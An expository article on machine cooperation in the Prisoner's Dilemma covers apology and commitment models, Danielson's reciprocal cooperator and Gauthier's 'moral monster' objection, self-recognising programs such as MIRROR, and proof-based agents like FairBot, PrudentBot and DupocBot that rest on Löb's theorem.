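A third condition, on δ, keeps out players that accept the agreement, defect and never apologise. For *d* = 0.9, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, the conditions are ε < 18, γ > 1.08 and, if γ is 2, δ > 2.15. The cost of proposing hardly matters because the players spread it over about ten rounds.

With γ = 2 and δ = 2.5, the population consisted entirely of these committed apologisers 75% of the time. Without agreements, it consisted entirely of apologisers 23% of the time and entirely of players that defected without apologising 48% of the time. Han and colleagues calculated that apologisers could resist these defectors without an agreement only if cooperation gave the partner more than six times what the cooperator gave up. With the standard payoffs, the partner gains only twice what the cooperator gives up.

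Han and colleagues also added three reciprocators: tit for tat, generous tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Committed apologisers were the most common type over a range of error rates up to 20%. When the committed apologisers were removed, unconditional defectors prevailed. The reciprocators accepted agreements and apologised when playing with a committed apologiser, but could not repair mistakes this way when playing each other.

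In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest giving future robots the ability to make commitments and apologise. But the models assume that a partner forgives any sufficiently costly apology, which a real machine may not do. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with four language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They told the players what had supposedly happened in the previous round, let each apologise and offer compensation, and then asked both for their next move.

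This experiment used penalty points, so lower scores were better. A lone defector got 0 and the other player 10, while mutual cooperation gave each player 2 or 5, depending on the version. The table shows what happened in the 30 trials per model in which the first player had been the lone defector.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average amount | Mutual cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
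| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

The models chose whether to pay, so these figures do not show that compensation caused the cooperation. Claude's players cooperated with each other more often after apologies without compensation, in 9 of 16 trials, than after apologies with it. Mistral's first player paid every time and then cooperated in 18 of its 30 trials, but the copy it had compensated cooperated in only one.

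## Whether to cooperate with those who cooperate with everyone

A machine that detects that its partner is an unconditional cooperator gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A straightforward maximizer defects, while Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates because it does so with anyone it expects to cooperate. Danielson agreed with Gauthier that rational players can restrain themselves, but saw no reason for them to do so with a partner that would cooperate anyway.

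### Danielson's two cooperators

The players in Danielson's *Artificial Morality* are short programs in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. Before playing a single game, they can read each other's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such a rule from an intention that a player forms during the game and might later abandon. To succeed, a program must reach a move against many different partners, including copies of itself, and score well against them.

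Two of these programs are cooperating machines:

- The conditional cooperator cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return. Otherwise it defects.
- The reciprocal cooperator cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return and would defect if it didn't. Otherwise it defects.

The reciprocal cooperator therefore also checks how its partner would respond to defection. An unconditional defector would not return cooperation, so both programs defect against it. A conditional cooperator would return cooperation and answer defection with defection, so both programs cooperate with it. The two programs choose differently only against an unconditional cooperator, which would cooperate even with a defector. The conditional cooperator cooperates with it, and the reciprocal cooperator defects.

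Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price but doesn't give his goods away, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

Two such programs could wait forever for each other's decision, but Danielson's avoid this by examining each other's rules without running them (MacDonald 1996).

### Four machines in single games

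Here are the scores when the two programs play each other and the two unconditional players. Each cell gives the points for the machine on the left, and the last column gives its average score if it is equally likely to meet each of the four kinds.

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
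| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Against each partner in the table, the reciprocal cooperator scores at least as high as any other machine, so no mix of the four kinds can give another machine a higher average score. PrudentBot, a later program that decides by proving facts about its partner, also defects against unconditional cooperators.

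The reciprocal cooperator's lead over the conditional cooperator equals the share of unconditional cooperators in the population, so it is 0.25 points if they make up a quarter. Without unconditional cooperators, the two programs tie. If the other three kinds are equally common, both programs average 1.67 points and the defector averages 1.

The conditional cooperator can also fall behind the unconditional defector. It scores 1 point less than the defector against each unconditional cooperator and 1 point more against each conditional or reciprocal cooperator, so it is ahead only if conditional and reciprocal cooperators together outnumber unconditional ones. In a population of 60% unconditional cooperators, 20% defectors and 20% conditional cooperators, the defectors average 2.2 points and the conditional cooperators 1.8.

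### A moral monster?

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". He had hoped to show that players who pursue their own interests intelligently would end up acting morally. The reciprocal cooperator does little to support that hope, because it deals fairly with partners who can defend themselves but exploits those who cooperate with everyone.

According to Philipps, Danielson took up the moral argument, though he could have replied that the reciprocal cooperator was rational whether or not it was moral. He proposed an evolutionary test. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators by cooperating with them. Defectors prey on unconditional cooperators, so this support indirectly helps the defectors. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out the unconditional cooperators, and the defectors would then disappear too. Philipps, citing a 1988 article by Gauthier, compares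 this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

Defecting against unconditional cooperators can hurt defectors only indirectly, by leaving them fewer victims later. Suppose a quarter of the population are unconditional cooperators, a quarter are defectors and half are conditional cooperators. The unconditional cooperators and the defectors both average 1.5 points. If reciprocal cooperators replace all the conditional cooperators, the unconditional cooperators drop to 0.5, but the defectors still average 1.5 because conditional and reciprocal cooperators both defect against them.

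Whether it does depends on how the population changes. Suppose each kind of machine multiplies in proportion to its average score. Two populations start with 60% unconditional cooperators and 20% defectors. The remaining 20% are conditional cooperators in one population and reciprocal cooperators in the other. The table gives the shares of unconditional cooperators, defectors and the third kind, in that order.

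| Generation | With conditional cooperators | With reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 3 | 41%, 37%, 22% | 9%, 35%, 56% |
| 8 | 9%, 57%, 34% | 0%, 4%, 96% |
| 15 | 3%, 10%, 87% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

For the first two generations, defectors spread slightly faster among reciprocal cooperators than among conditional cooperators. But reciprocal cooperators exploit the same victims as the defectors and also cooperate with each other, so they soon overtake the defectors, whose share peaks at 35%, compared with 57% among conditional cooperators.

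Danielson's argument also applies after the defectors have disappeared. In a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators, everyone gets 2 points, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance. Once it passes one half, a newly arrived defector averages more than 2 and can spread. A newly arrived reciprocal cooperator does better than the others if there are any unconditional cooperators. If reciprocal cooperators arrive often enough, they will keep unconditional cooperators too rare for defectors to return.

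So Danielson was right that sparing unconditional cooperators can help defectors. This doesn't fully answer Gauthier, though, because the conditional cooperators in the table also got rid of the defectors, more slowly but without exploiting anyone.

Philipps tests the argument by replacing the rabbits and foxes with people. It would then support eliminating the careless so that profiteers lose their income, or getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis lose their main target. He thinks such examples show that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. He still takes the argument seriously, because people do argue this way about law and politics. Jeremy Bentham, for example, defended usury on the ground that usurers, like pikes among carp, shake people out of their sluggishness. His book was influential in Germany, where liberals abolished criminal punishment for usury.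 The criminal code of 1871 originally did not include usury as an offence, but this soon changed.

Programs differ from rabbits in that a designer can replace an unconditional cooperator with a conditional one, which scores at least as well against all four machines. An exploited program may therefore disappear from a tournament simply because its designer has improved it. Gauthier's objection is stronger if the machine acts for somebody, such as the customer who doesn't bargain, because that person bears the loss.

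Neither side can settle the matter by appealing to how constrained maximizers must treat people who take advantage of cooperation. In *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, Sobel (1996) argues that Gauthier's own definition does not require them to exclude straightforward maximizers from the benefits of their cooperation. In a two-player dilemma, they must refuse to cooperate with a known defector, because cooperating would earn them 0 instead of 1. In Sobel's earlier three-player example, however, Row and Column keep cooperating even though Level profits from it, because they would get less if they stopped. Excluding Level would be an additional policy that needs its own justification, and so would exploiting unconditional cooperators to keep defectors from benefiting.

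### Rules that punish exploiters

The four-player table leaves out machines that object to the way a partner treats others. Philipps points out that if one rule can respond to another, somebody can write a rule that responds to the reciprocal cooperator. He sorts the possibilities by level:

- At level zero, a player simply cooperates or defects, so there are two rules.
- A first-level rule responds to the partner's expected move. There are four, including the conditional cooperator's.
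- A second-level rule responds to the partner's first-level rule. There are 16, including the reciprocal cooperator's, which cooperates only with a conditional cooperator.
- A third-level rule responds to the partner's second-level rule. There are 65,536.

The game theorist Nigel Howard (not the Howard who invented MIRROR) studied a similar hierarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he found that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the first player copies the second player's move and the second follows the reciprocal cooperator's rule.

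Philipps also suggests that a computer could breed new rules by cutting and recombining old ones, as happens with chromosomes. The conditional cooperator cooperates with the first two first-level rules (unconditional and conditional cooperation) and defects against the other two (bullying and unconditional defection). A bully defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, so it responds to all four rules in the opposite way. If the two machines swap only their responses to the unconditional cooperator, the conditional cooperator becomes a reciprocal cooperator.

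Philipps's example of a third-level rule defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. Taken literally, it would cooperate with unconditional defectors and score 0 against them. Philipps admits that such a sweeping rule seems unreasonable, but he imagines rules that specialise in suppressing particular other rules.

A more careful version, here called an avenger, would behave like a conditional cooperator except that it always defects against reciprocal cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator can detect that cooperating would not change the avenger's move, so it defects too, and both get 1 point instead of 2.

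With avengers in the population, the reciprocal cooperator's lead over the conditional cooperator is

share of unconditional cooperators − share of avengers.

If 20% of the machines are unconditional cooperators and 30% are avengers, the reciprocal cooperator no longer benefits from exploiting the unconditional cooperators. It averages 0.1 points less than the conditional cooperator.

Punishing lowers an avenger's own score. An avenger gets 1 point from a reciprocal cooperator, while a conditional cooperator gets 2, so a designer who cares only about points would rather let other people's machines do the punishing. This fits Philipps's remark that specialised rules would need the support of other rules to survive. People do sometimes accept such losses. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* reports that most experimental subjects will carry out even irrational threats to punish unfair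 actions.

### What a readiness to exploit can cost

Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is more rational than the conditional one, even if nobody punishes it. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, each knows that the other would exploit an unconditional cooperator, so neither can safely cooperate first. Philipps asks whether it might be more rational to pass up some chances to exploit others in order to establish trust.

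Danielson's programs can recognise each other and cooperate, so the table doesn't include this loss. If two reciprocal cooperators defected against each other, each would get 1 point rather than 2. The reciprocal cooperator in the four-player field would then average 1.75, the same as the conditional cooperator. It would be ahead of the conditional cooperator only while unconditional cooperators outnumbered reciprocal ones, so it would lose its lead as it spread.

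Philipps's other reason is that bargaining takes time. He cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, where customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price, so they had no reason to haggle. The practice was very successful commercially, although Weber traced it to religious and moral motives.

A machine can also lose points by finding out whether its partner would tolerate defection. If a reciprocal cooperator loses 0.05 points this way in every game, it does better than a conditional cooperator only when more than 5% of the population are unconditional cooperators. If it reduces their share below 5%, it does worse.

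Philipps suspects that morality and rationality can coincide only temporarily, because players can always move to a higher level of reflection, where the two separate again. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs a formal proof.

Extortioners in repeated games do badly against each other, and *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generous strategies replace them in large evolving populations. Reciprocal cooperators avoid doing badly against each other if they can recognise their own kind.

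### Competition among cooperators

Danielson later studied what happens when many kinds of reciprocal player compete. This work started from economists' models, which describe players by their preferences instead of their rules. The economist David K. Levine, in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed that people give some weight to an opponent's income as well as their own. The weight varies from person to person and depends on how altruistic each believes the opponent to be.

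Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, a player with such preferences cooperates under the standard payoffs if it gives its partner's income a weight above 1/2. If it gives more weight to the income of more altruistic partners, it is especially willing to cooperate with a player who cooperates with everyone, whereas the reciprocal cooperator defects against that player.

Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan showed that many kinds of reciprocal preference could survive evolutionary pressure. They conjectured that fewer would survive if reciprocal strategies had to compete with each other. Danielson (2002) tested this conjecture in *Competition among cooperators*, using evolutionary agent-based models, which simulate many individual players and let the more successful kinds spread. The players differed in their reciprocal preferences and played a variety of games.

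Danielson found that players needed reciprocity to achieve the best possible cooperation, but that reciprocity didn't guarantee it. In his simulations, players sometimes raced to what he calls the "moral high ground", and sometimes their preferences kept changing in unstable cycles. When he gave the players reciprocal mechanisms, hierarchies formed because some cooperators exploited others.

The reciprocal cooperator's lead in the four-player table is a simple example of such a hierarchy, but it disappears once no unconditional cooperators are left. Danielson's later results give less reason to expect equality in the long run. He concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, the interactions that evolve around it will probably be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change. A designer therefore can't assume that machines will end up treating each other equally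 well just because they all answer cooperation with cooperation.

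## Rules that wait on each other

A conditional cooperator's move depends on what its partner will do. If the partner follows the same rule, each move depends on the other, and the two rules may not determine what either machine does. Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, calls this Gauthier's coherence problem, because it arises when two constrained maximizers meet.

There are only four ways to respond to a partner's move: copy it, do the opposite, always cooperate or always defect. Here are some of the pairings:

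| Row's rule | Column's rule | Outcomes that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Always cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Copy | Copy | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | Either player cooperates alone |
| Copy | Do the opposite | None |

In the last pairing, if Column defects, Row must defect too. But then Column must cooperate, so Row must cooperate, so Column must defect. Of the 16 possible pairings, the 12 that include an unconditional player have exactly one outcome. Of the other four, two have two outcomes each and two have none.

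The computer scientists van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looked for cooperation among the outcomes that satisfy both rules. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that many interesting pairs have several such outcomes or none, so the method does not give a machine an algorithm for choosing its move.

### Programs that run each other

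For his imaginary tournament, Howard first considers a program that finds out what its partner will do by running it:

> Run the partner's program, with this program as its input.
> If the result is cooperation, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

This works against an unconditional player, whose program stops at once. But if both players submit the simulating program, Row's program starts a simulation of Column's. The simulated Column starts a simulation of Row, which starts another simulation of Column. Each simulation waits for the one inside it, so neither program ever makes a move.

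Howard's tournament rules therefore require every program to move within a fixed time. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a programming language without loops, so every program stops. It also gives anyone who submits a faulty program a lower payoff than any ordinary outcome would.

A program can also stop simulating its partner after *N* steps, copying the partner's move if there is one by then and defecting otherwise. When two copies of this program meet, each would have to simulate the other's whole run before copying its move. Simulating a step takes at least one step, and the two runs are equally long, so neither copy can finish the simulation within *N* steps, and both defect.

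Simulation works better if one program has more computing time than the other. Howard imagines a superior program that forecasts an inferior program's move and copies it. The inferior program then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so its designer should make it cooperate whenever it recognises the superior program. But there is always a larger *N*, so another program can forecast the moves of any program that forecasts others in this way.

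### Nigel Howard's hierarchy

Nigel Howard avoided the coherence problem by never letting two players respond to each other on the same level. His hierarchy starts with the ordinary dilemma, in which both players choose a move. One level up, Column instead chooses one of the four rules for responding to Row's move. This is the farmers' game, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection.

On the next level, Row chooses how to respond to each of Column's four rules. Column's rule determines Row's move, which then determines Column's move, so every pair of choices has exactly one outcome. Suppose Row cooperates with a Column that copies and defects against the other three rules. Column then has these options:

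| Column's rule | Row's move | Column's move | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |

Column does best by copying. If Column copies, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row cannot gain by changing its rule either. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium at this level and every higher one. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, since two players that defect whatever the other does have no reason to change. Anatol Rapoport later supported this solution instead of his 1966 argument.

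It is less clear how two players could use the hierarchy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would have to agree on which level to play and which of them should copy. Each would also need a reason to expect the other to carry out its visible intention, even when the other would score higher by ignoring it. A designer can solve the last problem by fixing the machine's rule in advance, but the machine may still meet another on its own level, such as a copy of itself.

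### Two players on the same level

Philipps lets two players meet on the same level of his own hierarchy. A rule must specify a move in response to each rule on the level below, so *n* rules on one level allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> on the next. His counts therefore rise from 2 to 4, 16 and 65,536, and the number of fourth-level rules has 19,729 digits. Philipps finds that more pairings leave the players' moves undecided as both players go up the hierarchy.

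Two conditional cooperators can get out of this difficulty because either one can safely cooperate first. If Row does, Column's rule requires it to cooperate too, so Row gets 2.

Two reciprocal cooperators cannot do the same, because each would exploit a partner that went first. A reciprocal cooperator has no such trouble with a conditional cooperator, which will return its cooperation rather than exploit it.

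Moving up a level solves the problem only if the partner does not move up too. Philipps gives an example from Chicken, where a bully is tough with soft players and soft with tough ones. When two bullies meet, their rules don't determine who gives way. If one moves up a level and is tough with any simple bully, the other gives way. If both move up, their rules again don't determine who gives way.

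Philipps therefore proposes that two players cooperate by default if they have the same rule and it does not determine their moves. Two reciprocal cooperators then get 2 points each. The default does not affect two unconditional defectors, because their rule already determines their moves. It also does not help when one player copies and the other does the opposite, because their rules differ.

He first considered Kant's categorical imperative as a default, but found it hard to apply because mutual defection is no less consistent than mutual cooperation, even though it brings both prisoners longer terms. His own default follows the proverb "Birds of a feather flock together", which he calls morally ambiguous, since even crooks can show solidarity with each other.

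According to Philipps, Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version of this default in *Artificial Morality*. Viminitz discusses Danielson's solution alongside one from 1988 by the philosopher Richmond Campbell. Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators can cooperate with their own copies because they only approximate the rules that define them, but they still cannot play every possible partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some pairings with the conditional cooperator produce no move, though the conditional cooperator seems sure of at least 1 point whenever a pairing does produce one.

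### Comparing texts

Philipps's default requires a way to tell whether two players have the same rule. The simplest test is to compare their programs letter by letter. Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann with the underlying idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Comparing two files does not require running either program, so the loop never starts.

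Tennenholtz uses this idea to define a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's text and returns a move or a probability of cooperating. The players then receive the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by changing only their own.

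Howard's MIRROR, which cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, solves the coherence problem exactly. Just before his paper was printed in 1988, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the general definition of program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot.

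The proof that two MIRRORs are in equilibrium is short:

1. If both players submit MIRROR, the texts match. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
2. If Row submits any other program, the texts differ, so Column's MIRROR defects.
3. Row then gets 1 − *p* if its program cooperates with probability *p*, which is at most 1.
4. Since 1 is less than 2, Row cannot gain by switching. The same argument applies to Column.

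The argument covers every program Row could write, because Column's move depends only on whether the texts match. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on LessWrong, gives essentially the same proof. MIRROR also cannot be exploited, since it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates too.

Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium. But Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that only the self-recognising program is stable if successful players multiply. As in Howard's tournament, a few MIRRORs outscore the defectors around them. A few defectors among MIRRORs get 1 point in every game, while the MIRRORs get 2 when they play each other.

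Program equilibrium can also divide the points unequally. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach any average payoffs they could get by each choosing its own probabilities of acting, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against partners trying to minimize its score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. Suppose the plan is that Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time. Row then averages 1.2 points and Column 2.4. Both players submit the same program, which contains this plan, follows its own player's part if the two texts match, and defects otherwise. Row would prefer a plan that gave it more, but if it submitted a different program, Column's would defect and Row would get at most 1 point.

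This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but here the threat of punishment works within a single game because the partner can detect a different program before moving.

### How a program can contain its own text

In Tennenholtz's version, the computer gives each program access to both texts. In Howard's tournament, a program receives only its partner's text, so it needs another way to get its own text for comparison. It cannot simply quote itself in full, because the quotation would have to contain another full quotation, and so on.

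Howard's solution is to store half of the program and rebuild the rest. Let A stand for a list of instructions. The whole program consists of A, followed by A again in quotation marks:

> A "A"

The instructions in A tell the program to check that the partner's text begins with the words this program has in quotation marks, and that the rest of the partner's text is those same words in quotation marks. Only the program's own text, A "A", passes both checks.

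Howard also wrote a version in the programming language BASIC. It has 37 lines: 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final line that marks the end. The program goes through its data twice. It first compares the stored lines with the partner's instructions. Then it puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and compares the result with the partner's data.

This technique is called quining, and it also works for more complicated rules. Nakayama uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to prove that, for any relation between two programs that an algorithm can always check, there is a program that cooperates with exactly the partners that stand in that relation to it. For MIRROR, the relation is being identical.

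### What one comment can do

Suppose Column's designer adds a comment to MIRROR, such as the date. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so Column's machine still follows the same rule as Row's. But the texts are no longer identical, so both machines defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

If ten designers enter MIRROR in a tournament and five of them add the same comment, each machine gets 2 points from four partners and 1 point from each of the other five. Its total is 13 instead of the 18 it would get without the comments, the same as if the other five were unconditional defectors. If all ten add different comments, each machine gets 9 points, as it would if all ten were unconditional defectors.

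A careless edit to Howard's self-quoting program can do even more harm. Suppose Column's designer adds the comment to the instructions but forgets to add it to the stored copy. Column's machine still looks for the original text, so it cooperates with Row's unaltered MIRROR. Row's machine finds a different text and defects, which gives Row 3 points and Column 0. Column's machine also defects against copies of itself. Nakayama proved that every self-recognising program of this kind has such a counterpart, which makes the same moves against every partner but has a text the original does not accept.

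Howard recognised that it is hard for a program to cooperate with more kinds of partner without being open to exploitation. One remedy is to give the program a list of the texts of programs it will cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues point out that the designer must then work out beforehand which programs will cooperate in return, and list only those. A program with such a list need not accept copies of itself. Howard describes two programs that cooperate with each other although neither recognises its own copy.

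Howard also suggests comparing only the part of each program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ everywhere else, including in their comments. However, each program would have to check that this part actually chooses its partner's move. Otherwise, a partner could include the right code without using it, and defect.

Nakayama instead lets a program cooperate with its "kin". In his main example, kin are programs that designers produce by systematically adding redundant instructions to a common ancestor. An algorithm can check whether two programs are kin, and any two kin of the same program are also kin to each other, so the whole family cooperates. With two redundant instructions to choose from, ten additions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different members. But members of different families still defect against each other, even if they follow the same kind of rule.

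The family cannot include every program that behaves in the same way, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same answers. Two programs might agree on every input tested so far and differ on the next. A program can still cooperate when it can prove enough about its partner's behaviour, and defect otherwise.

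## Cooperation by proof and by simulation

To cooperate with more partners than MIRROR does, a program has to work out what its partner will do, either by trying to prove something about the partner's code or by running it. Logicians and computer scientists have found ways to do both without getting caught in the endless loop that stopped Howard's simulating program.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which has this rule:

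> If there is a proof that the partner cooperates with this program, cooperate.
> Otherwise, defect.

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so a statement about numbers can describe what a program does.

FairBot is unexploitable. It cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that its partner cooperates, and Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so FairBot never gets 0. This guarantee depends on the axioms. Suppose a designer adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1. A partner that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1 will always defect, but this FairBot can use the false axiom to "prove" that the partner cooperates. FairBot then cooperates and gets 0.

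FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and defects against an unconditional defector, as Danielson's conditional cooperator does. But the conditional cooperator's rule depends on what its partner will do, so two outcomes are possible when two conditional cooperators meet. FairBot's rule depends on whether a proof exists, which has a definite answer.

Proof search gives a definite outcome even when FairBot's partner is designed to do the opposite of what FairBot does. No outcome satisfied both rules when they depended on the moves themselves rather than on proofs. The partner now cooperates if it can prove that FairBot defects, and defects otherwise. To prove that FairBot defects, it would have to prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that the search fails would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's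 second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The partner therefore finds no proof and defects, and FairBot defects because it cannot prove that the partner cooperates.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Both do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is surprising because neither is instructed to go first, so both searches for a proof seem bound to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), the mathematician Andrew Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

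The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "P is provable" and let ⊢ mean that Peano arithmetic proves what follows. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that P would be true if P were provable, then it can prove P. The system therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, even though everything it proves is true. If P is 0 = 1, for example, then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, and a system that could prove this would also prove 0 = 1.

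Now suppose that two programmers have written FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's. The proof has four steps:

1. By the programs' rules, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately. By step 1, both are then true. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
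4. Both FairBots' searches therefore succeed, and both cooperate.

This shows that they cooperate, but the reasoning that explains why is in the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Howard's program contained its own text. Here the sentence, Ψ, is "If Ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so the system can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ, it proves that both FairBots cooperate.
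2. If it is provable that both cooperate, then they do, because of how they are programmed.
3. So if Ψ is provable, both FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so these steps prove Ψ.
4. Ψ is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

Neither FairBot has to go first, because the proof doesn't start from either one's move. The proof also doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so they can be in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues note that the two programs can even use incompatible axioms. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

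Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. If Row switches to another program and Column's FairBot still cooperates, Row's new program must be cooperating too, so Row still gets 2. If Column's FairBot defects, Row gets at most 1.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets only 2 points from an unconditional cooperator, when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

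- Peano arithmetic proves that the partner cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the partner defects against an unconditional defector.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot exploits it, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots. Like FairBot, and for the same reason, it cannot be exploited.

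The stronger system, PA+1, consists of Peano arithmetic and the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot would fail its own test. Proving that a PrudentBot defects against an unconditional defector requires proving that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can prove that the defector defects, but it can't rule out that it also proves the opposite, because that would mean proving its own consistency. PA+1 can rule this out. Once both PrudentBots pass this test, only the other condition remains, and Löb's theorem applies as it does to FairBots.

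Barasz and colleagues studied a family of programs that act on provable facts about their partners. They proved that such a program can't both cooperate with FairBot and exploit an unconditional cooperator if it looks only at how its partner treats it. To do both, it must also test the partner against a third program.

This test differs slightly from the reciprocal cooperator's, which checks whether the partner would defect if the reciprocal cooperator did. Suppose a partner cooperates with every program except the unconditional defector, which it recognises by its text. PrudentBot cooperates with this partner and gets 2, although the partner would have cooperated even if PrudentBot had defected. A reciprocal cooperator would defect and get 3.

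In *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2026) and Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies program games, discussed whether it is wise to exploit unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld pointed out that a designer might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot gets 3 from the unconditional cooperator but only 1 from the other program, while FairBot gets 2 from each. PrudentBot therefore does better than FairBot only if the designer picks the unconditional cooperator more than half the time.

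So an unconditional cooperator may be part of a trap if its designer knows the theory, but in actual tournaments it is more likely to be a mistake. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries do nothing useful, for example because they only check whether the partner's code contains a particular word. In such tournaments, a program should score better if it exploits unconditional cooperators.

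### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined so far isn't really a program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch therefore gave FairBot a limit of *k* characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

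Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Other writers call them DupocBot and CupodBot:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a proof that its partner | cooperates | defects |
| If it finds one | cooperates | defects |
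| If it doesn't | defects | cooperates |
| Never ends up | cooperating alone | defecting alone |

The limit matters even against the simplest partners. If *k* is 10, CupodBot cooperates with an unconditional defector and gets 0, because no proof that the partner defects fits into ten characters. If *k* is a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

With a large enough *k*, two CupodBots defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. This happens even though CupodBot seems the nicer of the two, since it gives its partner the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. By Löb's theorem, if both programs will do something once they have proved that the other will do it, then both will do it, whether that means cooperating or defecting. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members to predict what two DupocBots would do. After five minutes' discussion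 in small groups, around 95% expected the proof search to run out and the programs to defect.

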